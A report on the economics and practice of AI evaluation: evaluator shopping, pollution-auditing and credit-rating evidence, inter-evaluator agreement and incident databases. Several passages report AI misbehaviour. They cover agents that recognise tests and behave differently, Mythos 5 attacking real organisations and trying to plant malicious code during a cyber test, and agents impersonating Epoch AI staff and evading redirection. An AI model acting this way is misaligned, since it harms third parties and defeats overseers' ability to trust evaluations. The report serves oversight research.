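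All these figures assume that evaluators make mistakes independently, but real evaluators may share methods and blind spots. Suppose that 15% of dangerous models have a flaw that no current test can find, and that evaluators make independent mistakes on the rest, so that each still misses 20% of dangerous models overall. Shopping then succeeds 37% of the time instead of 67%. Publishing all five reports also helps far less, because 15% of dangerous models still get through.

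A developer can also shop for a better score from a single evaluator by submitting many versions of a model. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Singh and colleagues on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models based on users' preferences. Meta privately tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4. In simulations by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the expected best score by about 50 points. Some variants may really be better than others, but the highest score is also partly due to luck.

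### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on letting companies choose and pay their evaluators comes from a study in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Before the study began, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that these reports were unreliable. A factory could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), less than the cost of taking the measurements. This suggests that some auditors never took them.

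Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. They took all 473 eligible factories in two regions and randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Factories under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 on average.
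- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also arranged unannounced repeat readings at some factories under the old rules. They found that 29% of audits there falsely reported pollution within the legal limit, often by reporting readings just below it. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to file such false reports, and the factories they audited also polluted less. The dirtiest factories cut their pollution the most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for the worst offenders.

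Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and their reports were more truthful where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

The experiment can't show how much each rule contributed, because the researchers introduced them as a package. They argue that the rules depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would still attract business despite the repeat visits. If nobody repeated the readings, an auditor could collect the higher fee and also take a side payment from the factory. Non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus brought further improvement in the second year.

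An AI regulator that copied these rules would probably gain less, because AI evaluators have few measurements as clear as chimney readings. Two engineers who sample the same chimney within a fortnight should get similar readings, so a large difference is good evidence of a false report.

### Vehicle tests in New York and Chile

Drivers usually want their cars to pass an emissions test even if the cars pollute. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 private stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations couldn't compete by charging less. Most also did repairs, and an owner whose car failed was 11% less likely to return the following year.

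Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points, from an average of 93%. This means one extra competitor led a station to pass about one more of every 100 cars that should have failed.

The effect is small, and the study was not an experiment, but the details fit leniency better than other explanations. Competition made no difference at stations that test only their own organisation's fleet and so have no customers to lose. It had a larger effect on older cars (0.25 points), whose results are easier to fake, and almost none on newer ones. Recently opened stations, which needed customers most, responded to competition more strongly than established ones.

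In Chile, competition had a much larger effect. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) examined more than 15 million vehicle inspections in over 50 local markets, about half of which had a single operator. When the government brought in a new competitor, the chance of passing at an existing station rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions part of the test rose from 90% to about 95%, so stations failed about half as many polluting cars. Air pollution in those markets increased by about 20%.

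The largest change came when a monopoly ended, and further competitors added little. Barahona and colleagues think this explains the New York result, because stations there had faced competition for years and many were already lenient. They tested this by applying the New York method to Santiago, where many operators compete, and again found almost no effect, even though Santiago's emissions readings show clear signs of misconduct.

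If AI evaluators respond in the same way, approving a second one would lower standards more than approving a sixth. However, a developer has more reason than a driver to want an accurate test, because a disaster caused by its model could ruin it, while a driver suffers almost none of the harm from a car's exhaust. A cautious developer might therefore want a strict test for its own use, though it could still prefer to publish the results of a lenient one.

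### Credit ratings after Fitch's expansion

A company that issues bonds pays rating agencies to judge how likely it is to default. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated this business until Fitch expanded. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew faster in some industries than others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used these differences to study how the two older agencies responded.

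The older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch had a larger share. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share was associated with a one-step upgrade, such as from A− to A, for about one company in five. The estimate fell to one in nine when the researchers compared each company with itself over time and adjusted for its finances.

Ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one calculation, where Fitch's share was low, companies with speculative ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with safer, investment-grade ratings. Where its share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

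Shopping for ratings probably doesn't explain these results. Moody's and Standard & Poor's rate nearly all US corporate bonds whether or not the company pays them, so a company can add a rating from Fitch but can't suppress the other two. Becker and Milbourn instead suggest that competition made a good reputation less valuable. An agency will turn down easy money today if protecting its reputation will earn it large profits for years, but competition reduces those profits. If Becker and Milbourn are right, adding evaluators could lower standards even if developers had to publish every result.

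Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute the finding. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, they found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. Regulation may matter too. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government debt ratings, reports signs that the smaller agency DBRS used lenient ratings to gain business, but also that regulatory pressure weakened this tendency.

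Competition can also improve information. Becker and Milbourn cite a study in which ratings of insurance companies became more informative when a second agency entered the market. They cite another in which competition had good effects among stock analysts, who are paid indirectly by investors rather than by the companies they assess.

Who pays an evaluator may matter more than how many evaluators compete. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared a rating agency paid by the companies it rates with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

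### Models of AI evaluators

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models Hadfield and Clark's proposal as a game with 50 private regulators and 50 AI companies. Each regulator first decides whether to invest in good tests. In the main example, a regulator that invests has a 60% chance of detecting an unsafe company, and one that doesn't has no chance. The companies see this choice and then decide whether to take safety precautions. Those that skip them develop AI faster but risk a disaster. Over time, regulators and companies tend to copy their highest-earning peers.

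Bova and colleagues compare two ways for a government to pay regulators. A *bounty* rewards a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A *vigilant* incentive pays it for every company it oversees, but the government takes the money back if the regulator misses unsafe behaviour.

Suppose good tests cost a regulator 1 unit, the government pays 1.2, and companies behave safely only if their regulator has good tests. Under the bounty, a regulator with good tests catches nobody, because its companies behave safely, and it loses 1. A regulator without them breaks even, so regulators stop investing and companies stay unsafe. Under the vigilant incentive, a regulator with good tests keeps its payment and gains 0.2. A regulator without them has to return the payment and breaks even, so regulators do better by investing.

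The vigilant incentive works less well if companies behave unsafely whatever their regulator does. Even a good regulator then misses many unsafe companies and loses money, which slows the move to safer behaviour. A larger payment to regulators would solve this, but it would also encourage them to hold companies back when the risks are low.

The game has two important limits. It matches each company with a regulator, so it doesn't model companies leaving a strict regulator for a lenient one. It also assumes that the government can find out what regulators missed, and Bova and colleagues stress that this requires strong public monitoring.

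The October 2026 simulation by Dave and colleagues includes an evaluator that depends on fees. It models six AI developers, their customers and funders, a regulator and one evaluator over 40 rounds. Its main subject is whether evaluators should keep their test questions secret. In a side study, developers can pay to submit several versions of a model, publish the best score and learn about new tests early.

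Dave and colleagues ran this side study twice with language models making the main decisions. Both times, the gap between published scores and customers' satisfaction widened slightly, and developers spent a little less of their budgets on safety. Two runs are too few to estimate an effect's size, and the researchers present the simulation as a source of hypotheses rather than predictions. Because the simulation had only one evaluator, it can't show whether developers would choose a more lenient one.

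### Assignment and pooled fees

Assignment by an authority, central payment and repeat checks are the only main remedies with experimental support. That support comes from the Gujarat experiment, which tested them together as part of a package rather than separately.

Assigning evaluators removes the reward for leniency. If an authority chose Larkfield's evaluator each year, the evaluator would no longer risk its next contract by issuing a warning. But random assignment requires a good supply of evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, and more of them volunteered than the researchers could use.

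Perhaps only three bodies can competently test whether a model could help someone build biological weapons. If one has recently advised Larkfield and another has no free staff, only the third is left. If that one is busy too, the authority must delay the release, accept a conflict of interest or send a less competent body. The authority could run a separate lottery for each speciality and give bodies with more staff more of the work, as the researchers did in Gujarat. This would prevent bad matches but would not increase the number of experts.

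Barahona and colleagues suggest assigning drivers to stations but letting them switch if they pay a tax or trade places with another driver. An AI developer might likewise pay to replace an evaluator it had good reason to distrust, for example after a leak. The charge would have to be very high, because a wealthy developer might pay a small one to escape a strict evaluator.

Their preferred remedy is a single operator in each area, with operators competing for the government contract rather than for individual customers. An AI regulator could hold a similar competition for each type of risk. The winner would have no rival evaluating the same type of risk to undercut it, but there would also be no second opinion. The losers might also dismiss their specialists, leaving nobody to replace the winner when its contract ended.

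Under a pooled-fee system, an authority collects money from developers and pays the evaluators itself, as Anthropic's policy framework suggests. This doesn't require spare evaluators, but it does little on its own. If a developer still chooses its evaluator, the evaluator still wants that developer's business, even if the authority pays.

The authority also has to set the fee high enough, since an evaluator that loses money on each job will run fewer tests. In Gujarat the fund paid almost twice the usual price. For AI, the pool should also cover computing costs, so that an investigator does not have to depend, as METR did at OpenAI, on free use of the developer's models. Only a few frontier developers would pay into the pool, so their contributions would have to be compulsory. Otherwise, one unhappy developer could cut every evaluator's income by leaving.

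### Rotation and repeat checks

Rotation limits how long an evaluator can work for the same developer. Gujarat's old rules barred an audit firm from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and they let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. Under these rules, 29% of audits still wrongly reported that pollution was within the limit. Reports might have been even worse without rotation, but it is not enough when the client chooses the replacement.

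When there are few evaluators, rotation also loses knowledge, because a new team may need months to understand a developer's systems and may miss problems that the old team would have noticed. If only two bodies are competent, each will often take over the other's clients and may judge the other's work too leniently, as accreditors that evaluate one another may. Requiring the outgoing evaluator to hand over unresolved findings, as classification societies must, would reduce the loss of knowledge.

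Repeating some evaluations makes leniency more likely to be exposed. In the Larkfield example, repeating one in five would be enough to make honesty more profitable than leniency, provided that the second test reliably exposed leniency. But that evaluator had a $40 million business to lose. If Larkfield were its only client, it would have $10 million to lose, and a 20% chance of exposure would cost it an expected $2 million, less than the $5 million it would expect to lose by issuing a warning. An authority that supervises small evaluators may therefore need to repeat more tests or pay a bonus for accuracy.

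Someone also has to check the evaluators' work. The engineering colleges that checked auditors in Gujarat never audited the study's factories directly, so they had no clients to win by criticising the auditors. A second AI evaluator might compete directly with the first and so have an interest in finding fault. A government institute would be more neutral, but the checking would leave its staff less time to test other models.

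### Publication and liability

Full publication addresses the selection in the numerical example, even with only two evaluators. If Larkfield could publish the better of two results, a dangerous model would appear safe 36% of the time. If it had to publish both, and one warning were enough to stop the release, this would happen 4% of the time. However, a safe model would then face a false alarm 19% of the time.

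None of these studies tests a publication rule for AI evaluations. Such a rule would work only if someone knew how many evaluations had been done. Developers could register each one before it started, so that a missing report would be obvious. Developers might respond to the rule by commissioning fewer evaluations, which would waste scarce expertise. Evaluators would also have to leave some details out of the public version, such as how to get around a safeguard. If Becker and Milbourn are right about credit ratings, publication would stop developers from hiding bad results but wouldn't stop evaluators from becoming more lenient.

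Liability would make evaluators pay for missing dangers they should have found. It works much like the vigilant incentive, so it has some support from theory. The FRONTIER Act similarly takes away the licence of an IVO that missed a problem, but it protects IVOs from most lawsuits.

While testing methods are still unsettled, courts would struggle to decide what a competent evaluator should have found. A non-profit with 20 employees also couldn't compensate the victims of a catastrophe. Once damages exceed everything it owns, raising them gives it no extra reason to be careful. It might refuse to test the most dangerous models, or protect itself by issuing warnings about nearly every model.

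Barahona and colleagues doubt that the Chilean government could credibly impose any penalty harsher than taking away an operator's concession. Where evaluators are scarce, even removing one is hard, so fines like those for classification societies would be a more credible threat.

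## Would two evaluators reach the same finding about the same AI system?

Two evaluators would probably not reach the same finding at the first attempt. In 2024 three government institutes gave the same model the same school maths test and got scores up to 6.5 percentage points apart. The gap shrank to 1.6 points after they compared their software. On a reading test, for which they wrote different instructions, the gap was more than nine points. Laboratories that test water or blood have routine ways to detect such differences, but AI evaluators are only beginning to develop them.

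### Why honest evaluators disagree

Suppose two evaluators, Ashdown and Brill, test how well Larkfield's new model can break into computer networks. Ashdown reports that the model completes 42% of the tasks, and Brill reports 55%. Both evaluators report honestly, and Larkfield publishes both results rather than only the one it prefers.

Ashdown may have tested an early version of the model, or one with filters that block requests for attack code, while Brill tested the finished model with the filters off. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in 2026 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses on its general-release models. Such a test measures what the model can do, which may be far more than an ordinary customer could get it to do.

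The evaluators may also have given the model different help. If Ashdown typed a short instruction while Brill spent a week improving its prompts and supplied a program that scans networks for weaknesses, Brill's higher figure partly reflects Brill's skill.

The budget for time and computing power can make an even larger difference. If a model succeeds at a task in one try out of five, an evaluator that allows one try has a 20% chance of seeing a success. Allowing ten independent tries and counting any success raises the chance to 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

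The same behaviour can pass under one evaluator's scoring rules and fail under another's. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AI agents in which some tasks were harmless but easy to carry out unsafely. In one task, an agent had to post messages from a file, and one message contained a password. The agent passed if it left the password out but failed if it refused the whole task, although another evaluator might reasonably have called the refusal safe.

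Two evaluators could both score a model at 42% on a test of risk and still reach opposite conclusions. One might recommend delaying any model that scores above 40%, and the other any model above 50%. More testing can't settle that difference, because they disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. If Ashdown's practice network looks artificial and Brill's looks like a real company's, the model may behave well in Ashdown's test and badly in Brill's. Repeating Ashdown's test might not reveal the problem, because the model could behave well every time.

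Recent Claude models internally treat a situation as a test, and let this shape a substantive choice, more often than earlier ones. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures from an automated audit, where this happened in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored it.

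cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, in direction or in size. Without one, an evaluator can't correct its results. It knows that the model may have behaved better than usual, but not whether the improvement was trivial or hid something serious.

Evaluators often read a model's written reasoning to find out why it acted as it did, but this may be getting harder. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch an AI system's bad behaviour are weakening. If the reasoning becomes less informative, two evaluators reading the same transcript will have more room to disagree about what it means.

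### What the joint tests found

The most direct evidence comes from an international network of government AI institutes. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network has run at least three joint exercises, mainly to compare methods rather than to rate models.

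The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first exercise. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all three showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, they used different prompts to see how much the prompt affected the results.

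| Institute | Maths score | Reading score | Prompt for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, then 96.2% after debugging | 77.5% | Four examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3% | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7% | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

The teams exchanged code and read the transcripts together to explain the maths results. They found that their software extracted the model's final answers in different ways and allowed it different amounts of text for its reasoning. On its own, Singapore's first score would have understated the model's ability.

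The reading scores differed because the American team had spent extra time improving its prompt, not because of a similar error. Each score was a fair measure of something slightly different. The institutes suggested reporting the range of results across several prompts and registering methods before testing starts.

A second exercise examined whether models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

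The third exercise tested agents, which can use tools as well as answer questions. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one part used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages to test whether two models would leak private information or assist fraud. Two other models judged the agents' behaviour, and human annotators then checked the verdicts. The annotators disagreed with one judge in about 23% of cases and with the other in about 28%. In most languages the judges were more lenient than the annotators because they missed nuances and inconsistencies.

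These percentages understate the disagreement because, as Seah and colleagues explain, the main count compares only passes and fails. If a person found that an agent had partly carried out a fraud and the judge model classified the fraud as completed, both answers counted as fails and therefore as agreement. An evaluator that relied on judge models alone could thus report quite different results from one that had people read every transcript.

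The other part of the exercise tested two models' hacking skills. The participating institutes first ran the same baseline: ten tries per task, the same setting for randomness, and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (words or fragments of words) per try. They then changed the conditions:

- More randomness made one model less accurate but hardly affected the other.
- Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes.
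- Removing a single tool or changing a single prompt had no significant effect on overall success.

So not every difference in method matters. But the exercise covered few models and variations and had limited statistical power. UK AISI also warns that a low token limit could hide the abilities of more capable models. It found faults in the test environment in 13% to 40% of the tasks that the models failed. An evaluator that missed such faults could conclude that a model is harmless when the evaluator's own software caused the failures.

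All three exercises compared public institutes that wanted to learn from one another and were free to share their code. Private evaluators that compete for clients may be less willing to share theirs.

### Two investigations of one incident

In a July 2026 hacking test, UK AISI gave Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations. In one case it tried to get malicious code into a real software project.

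The institute and Anthropic both investigated, and they published on the same day in October. Anthropic examined the transcripts of the nine runs. The institute built simulated copies of the original test and questioned the model about what it thought it was allowed to do. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less often.

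According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both bodies found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested. They disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because training had improved or because the models realised they were being evaluated.

This disagreement matters much more than a difference of a few points on a maths test. If training explains the improvement, the newer models should also behave better in ordinary use, but if they did better because they recognised the test, they may be no safer. Each investigator also has an interest in the answer, since Anthropic trained the models and the institute designed the test that went wrong.

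### How testing laboratories check agreement

Laboratories in other fields look for disagreement before it affects a real case, through *proficiency testing*. An organiser prepares a batch of material, such as water with a known amount of lead, and sends identical samples to many laboratories. Each tests its sample without seeing the others' results. The organiser then scores each laboratory by how far its result lies from the reference:

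z = (laboratory result − reference result) / accepted spread

The accepted spread is the typical variation that the organiser considers reasonable for that kind of test. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory. A score beyond 2 in either direction calls for a review, and one beyond 3 requires the laboratory to find and correct the problem. Accreditors often expect the laboratories they approve to take part.

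Suppose the reference result for Larkfield's model is 42% and the accepted spread is 5 points. Brill's 55% gives z = (55 − 42) / 5 = 2.6, so Brill should review its work. A 5-point spread is realistic, because an evaluator that draws 100 tasks at random from a large pool and gives the model one try at each should expect roughly that much variation from chance alone. A difference as large as Brill's would occur by chance in only about one in a hundred such evaluations.

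The score shows only that Brill's result is unusual. Brill may have made an error or found a better way to draw out the model's abilities.

Whether a result passes also depends on the accepted spread. If the reference is the average of the three institutes' final maths scores, 95.8%, Singapore's first result would have scored −2.95 with a spread of 2 points, enough to prompt the search that found the software differences. With a spread of 5 points, it would have scored −1.2 and passed.

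If the reference is an average of the participants' results, laboratories that share a mistake will all look accurate. An evaluator that noticed something the others had missed could get the worst score.

### Why AI lacks a stable reference sample

A developer may change a model that it runs on its own computers at any time, by updating it, adjusting its filters or replacing it, whereas a sealed bottle of water keeps roughly the same amount of lead from one month to the next. Test questions can also become easier for later models if the questions leak into the data that developers use to train those models.

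A deeper problem is that evaluators have no known correct answer to check their results against. A chemist who weighs lead before adding it to water knows what a test of that water should find, but nobody sets a model's hacking ability to a known level. The measured ability depends on the prompts and tools used, and better ones may raise it a year later even if the model hasn't changed.

An organiser could solve part of this problem by keeping an exact copy of a model, with its software, settings and tools, for every evaluator to test. Models that anyone can download are easiest to keep, which is one advantage of using Llama in the pilot. For a private model, the developer or a government institute would have to store the copy securely and keep suitable computers running, because hardware can also affect results.

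A retained model would help find software errors and careless scoring. It would be less useful for checking whether an evaluator can test the newest models, which are more capable and may be better at recognising tests. Evaluators might also learn the old model's quirks and prepare for them, so an organiser would need several versions and should keep some secret.

An organiser could test evaluators against a known answer by training a model with a deliberate flaw, such as a habit of lying about one subject, and recording which evaluators find it. However, a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose during normal training, so a good score would show only that an evaluator can find planted flaws.

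### Stating how much lies behind a finding

Two reports can have the same wording even when very different amounts of work went into them. Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice and is the recommended baseline for frontier AI, though auditors at this level still rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly describe a particular system. AAL-2, the proposed near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access to private information, less trust in the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any deception by the company that would materially affect the findings.

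If Ashdown worked at AAL-1 and Brill at AAL-2, a reader would have some reason to trust Brill more. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions change. Two reports written three months apart could then disagree without either being wrong.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises one objection in its title. An auditor with complete access can still run a poor test, and two AAL-2 audits could differ as much as the institutes' reading scores did.

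In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) supports a role for outside evaluators but thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", a doubt that applies to any such scheme. Companies don't make standardised claims about safety that an outsider could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on them.

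Her objection is strongest for claims about a model's intentions. An auditor with enough access can check whether a company ran the tests it promised or restricted who could copy the model. It would make sense to give each conclusion its own level, so that a well-supported finding about security doesn't make a weak one about deception seem more credible.

### When an evaluator's agents reached Epoch AI's website

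An evaluator can also cause harm while testing. In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, an evaluation firm, gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research group that publishes AI benchmarks, for benchmark answers that did not exist. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* lists three events in which agents probed the site and impersonated its staff. The agents accessed no private data.

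Both organisations published accounts in November, which Neely (2026) summarises in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*. Trajectory Labs tried to redirect the agents to a local copy of the website, but the agents identified it as a copy and twice returned to the real one. The firm also described a gap in its oversight while a manager was on medical leave.

Epoch AI proposed three minimum standards for evaluators: informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards. UK AISI made similar changes after its own incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs evaluations. It had already told GitHub, the software platform its agents had misused,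 about the incident and planned an independent review by METR.

Consent is the hardest of the three standards to apply, because an agent with open internet access could reach a website whose owner was never asked. An evaluator could seal the test off from the internet, but the agents in the Trajectory case recognised a copy, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Evaluators therefore have to give up some realism for safety, and two evaluators who make this trade-off differently may get different results.

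Neely points out that no regulator made either organisation publish, and argues that each was careful because it knew the other would publish too. This pressure works only if the people affected notice and can make themselves heard. A small business might never learn that an evaluator's agents had tried to enter its website. A government that designates evaluators could make approval conditional on meeting the three standards.

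### Rules on evaluators' independence

The AI Evaluator Forum, a membership body for evaluators, has a standard, AEF-1, that covers independence, access and transparency. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to use it. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard's rules on conflicts of interest have serious gaps.

AEF-1 covers whether evaluation staff currently work for the developer or its direct competitors, but not whether they recently left or are discussing a job there. During METR's assessment of Anthropic before the company's planned share sale, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR could still truthfully answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

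The standard also bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator. It does not expressly bar a rival from doing so, although an evaluator must disclose a rival's shareholding. This matters when two evaluators disagree, because a rival might welcome a harsh finding as much as the developer would welcome a lenient one. Bak-Coleman shows that the gaps in the rules, which look easy to close, leave room for bias, but does not show that any particular finding was biased.

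### Which disagreements are useful, and who should settle them

In September 2026, more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), after several frontier companies had called for outside evaluators to work inside them. The letter asks each company to host several evaluation organisations and to encourage them to disclose how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company staff.

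Disagreement is most useful when the evaluators worked separately and kept good records. If they agree on a method too early, they may miss the same problems. They should record their first results and then exchange logs, as the three institutes did with their maths scores.

Averaging Ashdown's 42% and Brill's 55% would throw away information. If Brill's software wrongly counted failures as successes, Ashdown's figure is more accurate. But if Brill's logs confirm that the model completed the extra tasks, it has those abilities, and Ashdown didn't draw them out. For the same reason, one confirmed way around a safeguard outweighs many failed attempts to find one.

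The evaluators are best placed to settle questions about what happened in a test, because they know their own methods. If they can't agree, a third body with no stake in the outcome could repeat the disputed part. A government institute could do this for private evaluators, but someone else would need to check the institute's own work, as UK AISI recognised when it turned to METR.

The developer should be able to correct factual errors, but it shouldn't choose between the findings. Evaluators shouldn't decide how much risk the public must accept, either. If Ashdown and Brill agree on the evidence but set different thresholds, a public authority should choose the threshold and publish its reasons.

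An authority also needs a rule to follow until the dispute is settled. If a credible finding points to catastrophic harm, the authority could delay the release and set a deadline for the repeat test, so that a mistaken warning doesn't block a safe model indefinitely. For smaller risks, it could allow the release and publish both findings.

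## How can incident reports held by several bodies be combined?

When several bodies each hold some of the reports, they can count one event several times or miss a pattern because each sees too little of it. Common fields and shared reference numbers reduce both errors, and software security has relied on shared numbers since 1999. Linking reports without revealing who filed them is harder.

### One event, many reports

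In the earlier example, a hospital's agent found a password and raised a dosage limit. Suppose Larkfield reports this to a state agency, the hospital reports it to a health body, and the firm that installed the agent reports it to a security body. Adding up the three bodies' totals would count the event three times.

The AI Incident Database (AIID), which groups news stories and other public reports by the event they describe, shows how large this error can be. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) counted 4,743 reports of 962 incidents in the database, with up to 58 for a single incident. Counting each report as a separate incident would have overstated the number of incidents almost fivefold.

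The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar collection called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which groups news stories automatically. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIM groups stories within a four-day window, so an event that stays in the news for longer can become several entries.

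Removing duplicates doesn't settle what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIID for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, covering two conversations, and 12 for 2025, covering an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 conversations because some entries described many users at once.

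### A pattern that no body can see

Suppose a body issues a warning once it has five similar reports, and eight hospitals report that an agent used a password it found in a shared file. A single body would issue the warning after the fifth report. If four bodies receive two reports each, none of them issues a warning.

The reports may be split unevenly among the four bodies, but if each hospital picks a body at random, there is only an 11% chance that one body will receive at least five of the eight reports.

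The bodies could lower their thresholds to two reports, but this would cause more false alarms. Suppose coincidence produces an average of one similar report a month nationwide. A single body with a threshold of five would raise a false alarm in about 0.4% of months. If the reports were split evenly among four bodies, each with a threshold of two, at least one body would raise a false alarm in about 10% of months.

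### Two AI databases with six fields in common

*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compares AIID with the AIAAIC Repository, another public collection. In May 2024, AIID held 657 incidents and AIAAIC held 905. AIID covers harms and near harms from AI systems, while AIAAIC also accepts controversies, such as Adobe training an image model on competitors' images. Some of these controversies would not be incidents under the OECD's definition.

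AIAAIC and AIID shared only six data fields: incident number, title, description, date, developer and deployer (the organisation using the system). AIAAIC also recorded the country and sector but lacked AIID's field for who was harmed. A researcher counting health care incidents could filter AIAAIC by sector but would have to read AIID's descriptions to find them.

Researchers who pool these collections treat duplicates differently. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, analysed 9,705 entries from AIID, AIAAIC and AIM without removing incidents that appeared in more than one. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, used later versions of the same three collections and merged their records into 9,001 incidents, as follows:

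1. They joined records that shared an AIID number or a link to the same article.
2. A language model discarded AIM entries in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part.
3. Software grouped records with similar wording that were dated within 45 days of each other.
4. A language model divided each group into separate incidents.
5. The model then compared pairs of records that might still be duplicates. If it judged two records to be the same incident, it checked them twice more without seeing its first answer, and the majority decided.

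Allmendinger and colleagues told the model to keep records apart when unsure. A wrong match makes an incident disappear, whereas a missed match leaves a duplicate. Bodies that combine reports could link records instead of merging them, so that an analyst can undo a mistake. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents in the news, similarly gives each article the number of its incident and keeps the article's details.

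The time window used to identify duplicate reports can change the incident count. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of social media posts about AI systems that scheme against their users, allowed up to 60 days between posts about the same product and type of action when grouping them into incidents. It also reviewed 14 viral incidents by hand. The study acknowledges that its method could miss duplicates and merge separate incidents.

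Even a well-organised public collection may be a poor guide to trends. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared AIID's records on self-driving vehicles with the reports that companies must file in California. The two sources agreed barely more often than chance on whether risk was rising or falling.

### Linking reports automatically

AIID's editors decide by hand which incident a new report belongs to. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) tested whether software could help them, using 3,805 reports that editors had already linked to 815 incidents. A language model converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The software then ranked the incidents by how close their numbers were to the report's.

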